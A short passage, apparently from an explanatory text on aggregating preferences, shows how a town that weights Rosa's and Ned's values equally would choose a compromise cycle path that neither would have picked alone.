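If the town weights the two values equally, it builds the cycle path, which neither Rosa nor Ned would have chosen alone. Each of the other projects is what one of them would have chosen, but is worth nothing to the other. The cycle path gives both of them more than half of what they wanted. They might well be happy with it, but the town would have to show them the result and ask to find out.
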